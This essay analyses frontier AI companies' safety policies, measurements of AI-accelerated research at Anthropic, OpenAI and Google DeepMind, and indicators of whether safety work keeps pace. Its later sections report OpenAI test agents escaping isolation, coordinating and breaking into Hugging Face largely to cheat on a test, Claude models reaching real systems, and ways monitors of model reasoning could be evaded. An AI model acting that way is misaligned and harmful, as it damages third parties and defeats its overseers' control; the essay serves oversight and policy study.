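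The first company to offer such a model could not have used this defence, because nobody else was offering one. Marginal reasoning therefore restrains a leader more than its followers, if the leader applies it honestly.

It is also a poor defence for a company whose AI is speeding up frontier research. If Anthropic's models help it build something no rival has, the rivals' existing models don't make that step less dangerous. Anthropic's agents are also no less likely to sabotage its research just because another company's agents are worse.

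### Google's and OpenAI's versions

When Google decides whether a model's safeguards against misuse are good enough, it may consider whether another company's public model has the same dangerous ability and weaker protections. If so, Google's release is less likely to add much risk, because attackers can use the other model instead. Google's list of considerations for models that can automate AI research does not include this comparison. The omission is sensible, since a misaligned model inside Google is dangerous whatever its rivals do.

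Google relies more heavily on the rest of the industry for security. It writes that adopting certain protections would reduce the risk to society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". This makes sense if several companies have equally capable models, because a thief who can't break into Google can try the others. The argument is weaker if Google has a model that nobody else can match, which is when stealing it would be most valuable.

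A clause in OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival proceeds without comparable ones, but OpenAI must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to show this. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would even consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause does cover systems at the Critical level, though it allows OpenAI only to weaken safeguards, not to remove them.

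The minimum depends on the weakest competitor's safeguards. Suppose safeguards were scored from 0 to 10 and OpenAI normally required an 8. If a rival released an equally dangerous model with safeguards at 3, OpenAI could go down to 4. If another rival then released one with safeguards at 1, OpenAI could go down to 2. Each time, OpenAI would also have to judge that its change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, but that becomes easier as other companies' releases raise the existing risk.

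### Does it help if one company holds back?

Safeguards take resources that a less careful company can spend on research. OpenAI's new monitoring, for example, has a computing overhead of about 20% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). When Anthropic dropped its promise, Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

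Yet OpenAI later held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported. Its rivals had not promised to do the same. This suggests that a leading company can withstand a limited pause. A long halt to all its capability research would set it back much more.

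The main argument against the ecosystem measure is that companies influence one another. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen their commitments further. If so, Anthropic's pace helps set its rivals' pace, so it can't treat theirs as outside its control. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, said on resigning that the two companies were more focused on beating each other and global competitors than on safety, according to Fortune (2026).

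GovAI worried in March that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing more in return. By July, companies were backing away from safety pledges, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). That fits GovAI's concern but doesn't show that Anthropic caused the retreat, since all the companies were under similar competitive pressure.

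The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, organised a more public attack in November. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing "to build it first", and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". It appeared the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the physicist Max Tegmark and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

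Constantin (2026) reported in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the dropped promise to pause was one of the organisers' main charges. "Weakened" is fair, but "quietly" is not, because Anthropic published the change with its reasons. The length and variety of the list are also little evidence of which threshold would be better. People who want AI to advance as fast as possible and people who want it to stop can agree that Anthropic's safety branding is misleading, but they would not agree on a speed limit.

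Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, made a more relevant criticism when he warned of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". If safety requires staying ahead, almost any acceleration can seem justified as long as a less careful rival is close behind. A company that relies on this argument should be able to say what evidence would persuade it to slow down anyway.

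Amodei had answered similar criticism in October, a month before the statement. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, had complained, among other things, that Anthropic had ended its promise to pause. In his reply, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic's strategy had always been a "race to the top", in which it raises standards across the industry by showing that responsible development is possible. He said this works far better if the company is at the frontier. He defended the policy changes as necessary for flexibility and listed costly decisions Anthropic had made for safety, including strict biological safeguards and support for regulation.

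Those decisions are evidence that Anthropic will give up some revenue for safety, but they don't show that its rivals follow. The spread of safety frameworks is better evidence of that, since 11 other companies adopted one after Anthropic did. But if those companies were copying Anthropic, they may also copy it when it weakens its promises.

### What ecosystem readiness would include

Setting a threshold based on ecosystem readiness would first require assessing how well other developers protect their models. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades. Mistral told Axios that the approach penalises open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need, and that it is risky to let a few companies decide behind closed doors what is safe. A poor grade doesn't by itself mean that a company's models are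 dangerous. If its models are weak, a company may be within its safety range even with weak safeguards, while a company with better safeguards may be outside its range because its models are far more capable.

Outside auditors could make the comparison more reliable, because a company can't inspect its rivals' internal systems. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it was starting to work with four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to assess its alignment, safeguards and monitoring. METR had also examined Anthropic's research from inside the company. To judge the whole industry, auditors would need similar access to every leading developer, including those with the most to hide.

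Legal duties would help with the collective action problem more directly, because a company that obeys a law doesn't fall behind rivals that have to obey it too. According to GovAI, the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. California's law, SB 53, mandates quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, and the EU's code of practice calls for safety and security reports. These reports could inform regulators about several companies at once, but a regulator that learns a company is unready also needs the power to act.

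Companies have begun to write separate documents for these laws. In May, OpenAI (2026) published one that covers the Californian law and the EU code, while keeping its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond them. Calvin argued that Anthropic's equivalent is weaker than its main policy and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. That would be a serious gap, because research acceleration takes place mostly inside companies. Amodei defended both the separate document and the policy changes as necessary for flexibility.

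GovAI argued that if collective action is the core problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Amodei replied to Calvin that Anthropic had played a key role in passing SB 53 and had wanted a stronger version. But in October, a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress leaked. Calvin objected that it would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the government to block a dangerous system. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted. He said its ideas about pacing were so new that it was still working out whether they could become legislation (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The draft therefore left out the kind of rule that would do most to solve the problem Anthropic had described in February.

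Ecosystem readiness also depends on how soon open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, catch up with the best closed ones. Users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, and the developer can't take it back. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months. In December, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model was about three months behind on general benchmarks. The two figures measure different abilities, so they don't show that the gap halved.

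Defenders have to be ready by the time open-weight models catch up with closed ones. Suppose a closed model gains a new ability to attack computer systems, and hospitals and power companies need 12 months to prepare. Even if the developer's own safeguards work perfectly, so that it would pass a test of its own readiness throughout, an open-weight model with the same ability arrives after three to seven months, and the defenders are then exposed for another five to nine.

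The same gap affects how much a pause could achieve. If every closed developer stopped for a year and open-weight developers kept their current pace, the open-weight developers would catch up within months and then move ahead. They might slow down after catching up, since following is usually easier than leading. Even so, a pause that left them out could give defenders less time than its length suggests.

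## Measurements of how fast AI research is going, June to November 2026

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met its speed threshold, though it based this on models it expected to build, not on those it already had. Five days earlier, METR had published a study of the pace of research inside the company. It found close to a doubling, but only for some kinds of task and against one baseline. Anthropic's threshold, as worded, requires slightly more than that.

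### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to work inside Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic also gave them its own analyses of how much AI speeds up its staff, and forecasts of a future model's results. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly for data analysis. Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

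*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff who worked on the study judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) left out the restriction to well-specified tasks, which matters because much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work may have been slower.

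The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR got a lower figure, 1.4, with models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

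Outsiders could not easily have found this acceleration themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the scores of Anthropic's public models could also be explained by a single jump in capabilities with Claude Mythos and improvement at the old rate otherwise. Including recent internal models makes that explanation hard to defend and raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

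METR's staff had not expected substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, which makes confirmation bias a less likely explanation for their findings. But readers can check only part of their reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public and redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

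Mowshowitz infers from the redactions that METR had a stronger case than it could publish. That may be true, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

The July version of Anthropic's policy requires the company to compare the pace of progress with two baselines, and to judge what caused any doubling and whether further acceleration is likely. METR's findings relate to each condition differently.

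| Condition | METR's evidence on the observed pace |
|---|---|
| Twice the fastest sustained rate without significant help from AI | About 2, if March 2024 to October 2025 was that rate |
| Twice the rate Anthropic would now expect without significant help from AI | About 1.7, by the calculation below |
| AI is plausibly a substantial cause | Met: perhaps 80% of the current acceleration |
| The trend seems likely to lead to more acceleration | Probably met: no obvious bottleneck over the next year |

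The figure of 1.7 follows from METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has risen from 1 to 2, AI contributed 0.8 of the increase and other causes 0.2. Without AI, the pace would have been 1.2, and 2 is about 1.7 times that. With the same 80% share, the overall pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one to be double the pace without AI. That is within the range METR considers possible, but well above its central estimate.

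Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version. She compared progress with the fastest sustained earlier rate and concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. She has a good case on that comparison, but the comparison with expected progress supports her conclusion less and is harder to settle because it relies on an estimated rate.

Anthropic can also meet the threshold by expecting a doubling, so the observed figures are less decisive. It relied on that expectation in November, after its public assessments had changed considerably over the previous year.

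In February, Anthropic supported its claim of very low risk from automated research partly with a survey of how its staff used its models. METR (2026) objected in its May review that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much. More importantly, METR thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI could substantially accelerate AI research before it could automate all of it. METR still agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low.

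By August, Anthropic was reporting that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It had become less confident of this because models had begun to score too high on its most concrete tests for those tests to measure further improvement (Benzinga, 2026).

The private version of the August report was less definite. Brinsa writes that its central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". That seems right, because no available method can distinguish 1.97 from 2. Even so, according to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed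 the threshold by July 15, the date the assessment covered.

Anthropic then amended its stock-market filing twice. In the original version of October 26, it warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it added that this had already occurred, and that it might soon meet the threshold, although it had not designated any current model as exceeding it. On November 10, it removed the sentence about current models and declared that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models.

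Outsiders can't check this declaration. The filing did not include the names of the future models, the amount of acceleration Anthropic expected from them, or a date. Anthropic had also redacted forecasts for future models from METR's study. It said it was still assessing the data and working out the implications. Zinner, writing two days later, found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

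It is still sensible to declare early that the threshold has been met, because the evidence arrives late. Benchmark scores reflect research a company has already finished. If a company doubles its pace and takes six months to notice, it will already have made a year's worth of progress at the old rate.

### Code, agents' time and capability

The companies have also published figures on their own use of AI, ranging from no speed-up to a twelvefold speed-up. The figures measure different things, at different stages between an employee's individual work and a finished model.

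In June, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day into the company's shared software as they had in earlier years. It warned that this figure was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, because it doesn't measure quality. Tom's Hardware reported further results from the same account. Claude was now writing more than 80% of the merged code, and in May it succeeded at 76% of the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, 50 percentage points more than six months before. In a recurring test of speeding up training code, Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

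The last result is a large improvement in one skill, but a company that runs its training code faster doesn't necessarily discover better ways to train. The count of merged code has the same problem. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that eight times as much code should mean that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' productivity under every economic model he considered. This assumes that each line is as useful and concise as before. If agents write two lines where a person would have written one, eight times as much code contains only four times as much work. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

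"Productivity" can mean several things. In April, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had made its employees about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives one literal reading of this claim, that the company would be equally happy to give up AI entirely if its technical staff could instead do four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The essay describes a gain of that size as very unlikely.

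By OpenAI's count, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in mid-August (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Kahn's article describes this as three days of research output, but the figure measures the agents' working time, which would include a day spent on a bad idea that added nothing to output.

Other details from OpenAI suggest that people still did much of the work that determines whether research succeeds. More than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and researchers delegated very little high-level planning. Use was also uneven, as the median researcher spent more than $600 a day on computing power for agents, while the heaviest tenth of users spent more than $7,000.

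The 3.1 figure leaves the speedup in AI progress very uncertain, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose 100 researchers work for a day while agents put in 310 agent-workdays. If an agent's day is worth a tenth of a person's, the total equals 131 days of human work. If it is worth as much as a person's, the total is 410. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so the rate of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Under that model, algorithmic progress would be between 1.1 and 2 times as fast as before. If algorithms account for half of AI progress, as in Anthropic's example of a baseline year, overall progress would be between 7% and 50% faster.

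Cotra also estimates that AI may have to speed up researchers about tenfold to keep overall progress at double its old pace, partly because the easy improvements run out sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported an approximately twelvefold speed-up for researchers from internal models, which could therefore be consistent with AI progress only doubling in pace.

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model had scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment. The following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one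 of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). The two statements are hard to reconcile unless AI's contribution grew quickly that autumn or offset a slowdown elsewhere.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, June: 8 times | Code merged per engineer per day |
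| Anthropic staff, autumn: about 12 times | Their own estimates of how much faster AI makes them |
| OpenAI, August: 3.1 | Agents' working days per human working day |
| Google DeepMind, October: no significant speed-up | Growth of an internal capability index |
| METR on Anthropic, November: about 2 times | Growth in capability on well-specified tasks |

Only the last two rows concern the pace of AI progress, which is what speed thresholds limit. They also show that the amount of code AI writes is a poor predictor of that pace. AI wrote most of the code at both Anthropic and Google DeepMind, yet METR found that the pace roughly doubled at one, while the other found no significant change.

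By its own October account, Google had not reached its threshold of substantial acceleration. OpenAI's September figures don't express its pace as a multiple of its 2024 pace, so they can't show whether it was close to its fivefold limit. OpenAI said it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. Its target date for an automated researcher able to choose its own questions was still March 2028, which suggests that it had not met its other indicator, an agent that surpasses human research scientists.

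### How the baseline determines the multiple

AI progress nearly doubled in speed long before anybody claimed that AI was doubling the pace of AI research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index rose almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two years before them, with a 90% acceleration in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and with AI companies' growing emphasis on reinforcement learning.

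Epoch AI's and METR's findings together show how much the choice of baseline matters. If the pace before April 2024 is set at 1, Epoch AI's 90% acceleration raises it to 1.9, and METR's further factor of 1.9 raises it to about 3.6 from October 2025.

| Baseline | Average pace in that period | Pace since October 2025 as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2024 | 1 | 3.6 |
| The calendar year 2024 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
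| April 2024 to October 2025 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| October 2025 to October 2026 | 3.6 | 1 |

The combination is rough, because Epoch AI tracked the best model from any company while METR's figure concerns Anthropic alone, but the differences between the rows are large. Anthropic's pace is well above the doubling threshold when compared with the years before April 2024. Even METR's lower estimate of 1.4, which included other companies' models, would come to about 2.7 on that baseline. The pace is almost exactly at the threshold when compared with the fastest sustained earlier period, the baseline Anthropic adopted in July. It is less than half of the required five when compared with 2024, OpenAI's baseline. Google's phrase "historical rates" does not specify any of these baselines.

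A baseline from before 2024 has a serious disadvantage. Reasoning models, the result of a new training method, would alone have brought the pace to 1.9, almost meeting a threshold of 2 with little or no help from automated research. Anthropic avoids this by using a later baseline and requiring AI to be a substantial cause of the acceleration. But a later baseline treats the faster pace reached in 2024 as normal, although that acceleration was just as real as the later one for the people who have to prepare safeguards.

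Estimates of acceleration also depend on the choice of benchmark. The forum essay *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, was growing about tenfold a year by early 2026, compared with about threefold before 2024. Tenfold growth is about two triplings, so the rate roughly doubled. Epoch AI found an acceleration of only 40% on the same kind of measurement and dated it to October 2024. METR's estimates of progress rose after it added longer tasks to its benchmark and removed flawed ones. Epoch AI also cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify, a limitation that also applies to METR's study of Anthropic.

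The forum essay predicted that the faster growth would be temporary, with a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable share of computing power and companies could no longer increase it so quickly. If growth slowed while AI sped up research, the result could resemble the earlier case where AI offsets a slowdown, which does not count under Anthropic's July wording.

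Some measurements would barely show the 2024 acceleration. Kaplan (2026) discusses pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. This loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. A limit on speed that relied only on pretraining loss could therefore miss an acceleration that came mainly from reinforcement learning.

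Whichever baseline and benchmark a company chooses, none of these figures shows whether safety work kept up. A doubling at Anthropic could occur in Case A, where safety coverage grows faster than capability, or at a company whose coverage grows at its old pace until the margin runs out. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays does not separate work on testing a monitoring system from work on training the next model. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* added figures on the oversight of AI agents to those on AI's share of the research, but the thresholds still depend on the pace of progress. Google DeepMind's steady index is not evidence of safety either, because in Case B safety work falls behind while capability advances at its usual rate.

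## Attempts to measure whether safety work is ready, August to December 2026

To apply a relative-speed threshold, a company would have to estimate the most capable system its safety work can handle, and whether that limit is rising as fast as its models improve. Nobody can measure this directly. By autumn 2026, companies and outside reviewers were publishing partial indicators, but a company could do well on any of them while its safety work fell behind.

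| Indicator | What it captures | Who could check it | How a company could look better than it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards completed from a published list | Whether planned work gets done | Anyone, for the items the company publishes | Set easy goals or move the dates |
| Security level | Which attackers would probably fail to steal a model | Hired attackers or a government agency | Leave difficult attackers off the list |
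| Reviewed safety case | Whether the evidence supports a claim of low risk | Reviewers with inside access | Withhold evidence, or discuss only the dangers it has prepared for |
| Share of agents' actions overseen | How much of the AI's work is under observation | Auditors with access to the logs | Count trivial actions, or use monitors that rarely raise an alarm |
| Resources given to safety | The company's priorities | Auditors with access to the accounts | Relabel capability research as safety research |
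| Delay in finding and fixing flaws | How quickly safety work responds | Outsiders who compare the logs with the incident reports | Start the clock late, or stop looking |

### Anthropic's published goals

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* is the most detailed public list of this kind. GovAI describes the roadmap's goals as non-binding. By October 19, Anthropic had marked four of the goals it set in February as completed and one as retired. The table shows the main steps.

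| Goal | Target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | April 1 | Finished on March 29, with no follow-up goal |
| Start ambitious security research | April 1 | Two projects under way by April 2 |
| First phase of a project on isolated computer systems | May 15, later September 30 | "Broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
| Proposals for policymakers | July 1 | Declared complete on July 8 |
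| Check that Claude's training and behaviour match its published principles | October 1 | Partly met, retired on October 19 |
| Automated search for ways around the safeguards | January 1, 2027 | Completed on October 6 |

The automated search produced the best result. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of the old targets, compares the company's system with people who earn rewards for getting past its classifiers, the filters that block help with biological weapons. Across 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of classifier, the system beat the best human submission 23 times and matched it once. It took one or two days, while the human contests had taken weeks to months. This is good evidence that AI can speed up safety testing, but finding gaps sooner only helps if Anthropic also fixes them faster.

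The retired goal was to test Anthropic's alignment arguments thoroughly, probably by checking whether its methods could expose models that it had deliberately made misaligned. Anthropic did some of this, but less than it had intended. It also checked a sample of its training data, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped running the check routinely. Stopping may have been a reasonable use of staff time, but retiring the goal left the roadmap without a dated goal for alignment, which a count of four goals completed out of five would not show.

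The archive lets outsiders see when Anthropic changes a goal and what reason it gives. They can't check everything, because the company redacts some security details from the public version. Some goals are also easy to meet. For example, one current policy goal is to publish a proposal by January or explain why Anthropic decided not to.

Anthropic thinks its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027, and it expects to have achieved most of the roadmap's goals by then. However, its broadest security goal, a long list of improvements to its internal systems, has a target date of July 1, 2027. If the capability arrived in February, that work would be due about five months later, though Anthropic will presumably finish many of the improvements before July. Comparing these dates is a better way to judge whether safety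 is keeping pace than counting completed goals.

### Security and the attacker's effort

A security level states which attackers a company expects to keep out, so it connects a safeguard to a particular danger. Its strictness depends on which attackers it covers. In 2025, Anthropic made its ASL-3 standard easier to meet by removing sophisticated insiders from the attackers it covered.

A level can also become outdated even if the company's defences don't change. In the roadmap, Anthropic promises to maintain the rigour of its protections but says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". In May, it doubted it could run its research on isolated networks within the next one or two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October, it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

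The effort an attacker needs is easier to measure than a level of safety readiness. The British government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes how long the institute's testers took to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. That time rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. Every system tested still had some weakness that a determined tester could exploit.

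This measure has a natural unit, but the result depends on who is attacking. If AI made attackers 40 times faster, the improvement would disappear even though the safeguard had not changed. Anthropic's automated search suggests how quickly that could happen. A company that tested its safeguards only against people would overestimate how long they would withstand attackers using AI.

### A low risk that depends on weak models

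A safety case can combine several kinds of evidence in one argument. Anthropic's August Risk Report contains the fullest public example, although the forum post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* observes that Anthropic set out its reasoning more formally for misalignment than for automated research or weapons. The company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

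METR published a review of that argument on October 20, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk from Anthropic's July models was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

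The review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted or blocked their review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

Their reason for agreeing matters more for a relative-speed threshold than the agreement itself. Suppose that on the earlier scale no model below 110 could cause a catastrophe, whatever its goals or safeguards. Two companies each have a model at 100. The first has no safeguards that would work beyond 110, while the second has safeguards that work up to 130. A reviewer could correctly call the risk low at both companies.

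| | Safe up to | Time left at 10 points a year | Time left at 20 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on weak capabilities | 110 | 12 months | 6 months |
| Has working safeguards | 130 | 3 years | 18 months |

The first company's safety doesn't come from safety work, so more work of the same quality won't extend it. When its models pass 110, the company will need safeguards it has never had to rely on. The change could also be abrupt. One limitation Anthropic lists for its argument is that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

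Much of Anthropic's case depends on its models being bad at acting covertly. According to Mowshowitz, the company accepts that many of its other claims would fail if that one were false. For example, monitors that read a model's written reasoning are much less useful against a model that can plan without writing the plan down. One improvement in capability could therefore weaken several safeguards at once.

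Mowshowitz also objects to Anthropic's list of eight ways a misaligned model might do serious harm, which includes sabotaging safety research and copying itself out of the company. Anthropic knew about these eight dangers when it designed its defences, so Mowshowitz thinks that dealing with them is poor evidence that it could deal with dangers it didn't expect. A reviewer could test this by adding dangers the company had not seen in advance.

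### Anthropic's three measurements

In September, Anthropic proposed three measurements to help the public follow AI development inside the leading companies: how much of a company's research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported Anthropic's result for the share of research AI performs.

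The 26% figure gives an idea of how much there is to oversee, but it does not measure readiness. The same figure would be more worrying at a company that couldn't follow what its agents were doing than at one that could. A rise could result from a decision to trust the agents more, or from staff no longer having time to direct them.

The share of agents' actions under oversight is a closer measure of readiness, but it can improve while the danger grows. Suppose agents take a million actions a day and the company monitors 99% of them, leaving 10,000 unmonitored. If the agents then take ten million actions a day and the company monitors 99.5%, 50,000 go unmonitored, which gives the agents five times as many chances to do something that nobody sees.

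Computing power is unusual among these indicators because it measures safety and capability research in the same unit. Suppose a company triples its computing power and the share for safety falls from 10% to 5%. Safety research then has 1.5 times as much as before, while everything else has about 3.2 times as much. Security levels and lists of goals can't show this difference in growth. But computing power doesn't measure what the research achieved, because a small experiment may solve a more important problem than a large one.

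Anthropic expects its figures to change if companies coordinate on pacing. It also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, so that they can monitor these figures, verify safety practices and report incidents. If the evaluators could publish their findings, it would be much harder to improve a figure by changing what it counts.

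### Safeguards that were not running at OpenAI

The incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face shows that a high share of monitored activity can mean little. In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet, and most were supposed to work alone. But they got online, shared what they learned and broke into systems at both companies, largely to cheat on the test.

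METR investigated independently and found that roughly 700 agents had directly attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Earlier accounts had suggested that only one or two agents were responsible.

OpenAI already had automated monitors that read its models' written reasoning. It used them on many of its most advanced training runs and most of its staff's work with coding agents, but not on these tests. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the company's current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI also found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when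 run with ChatGPT's instructions and software.

OpenAI therefore had useful safeguards before the incident, and an inventory would have counted them. OpenAI ran the tests without them to find out what the models could do, which is a normal way to test for dangerous capabilities. But this meant the models had the fewest restrictions while attempting the most dangerous tasks. An average over all the company's AI use would not have shown this. A better indicator would report the share of AI use that is monitored for each kind of work, starting with the riskiest.

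OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations in which sufficiently capable models use tools. Other proposals made such monitoring a condition for going faster.

### How long flaws stay hidden

The time between a flaw's appearance and its repair is a promising indicator because companies can compare it directly with the pace of AI development. If a company takes four months to find and fix a typical flaw but builds a new model every three, the next model will often arrive before the repair.

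An OpenAI team noticed some of the agents' unauthorised activity in late May, but those who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand how significant it was. They repaired the affected system in a few days, but agents got back online the same day the repair was finished. The alert that led OpenAI to uncover the whole operation came on July 19, about seven weeks after the first observation and three days after Hugging Face publicly reported the intrusion.

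A company could report the early July repair as a quick response because it came only days after the problem was discovered, but the response took far longer if measured from late May. The indicator is useful only if it measures from the first evidence of a flaw, and even then it leaves out the time before anyone noticed a problem.

Flaws at Anthropic stayed hidden for longer. After the OpenAI incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude models had gained access to other organisations' real systems. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic discovered that its search had missed some records, which contained a fourth case from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent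 cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of about 481 million records. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged and found no other cases as serious.

The January case went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic also disclosed in August that it had not noticed a gap in its classifiers for eleven months. At the baseline of ninefold growth a year, effective compute grows about 3.6-fold in seven months. If progress is twice as fast, it grows 13-fold. A flaw that takes the same time to find therefore affects much more capable models when progress is fast.

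These discoveries reflect badly on the companies' earlier monitoring but well on their later searches. A limit on the average delay in finding flaws would therefore penalise the more careful company, because one that searches 481 million records will find more old flaws than one that searches none. Evaluators could avoid this by planting harmless flaws and measuring how long the company takes to find them.

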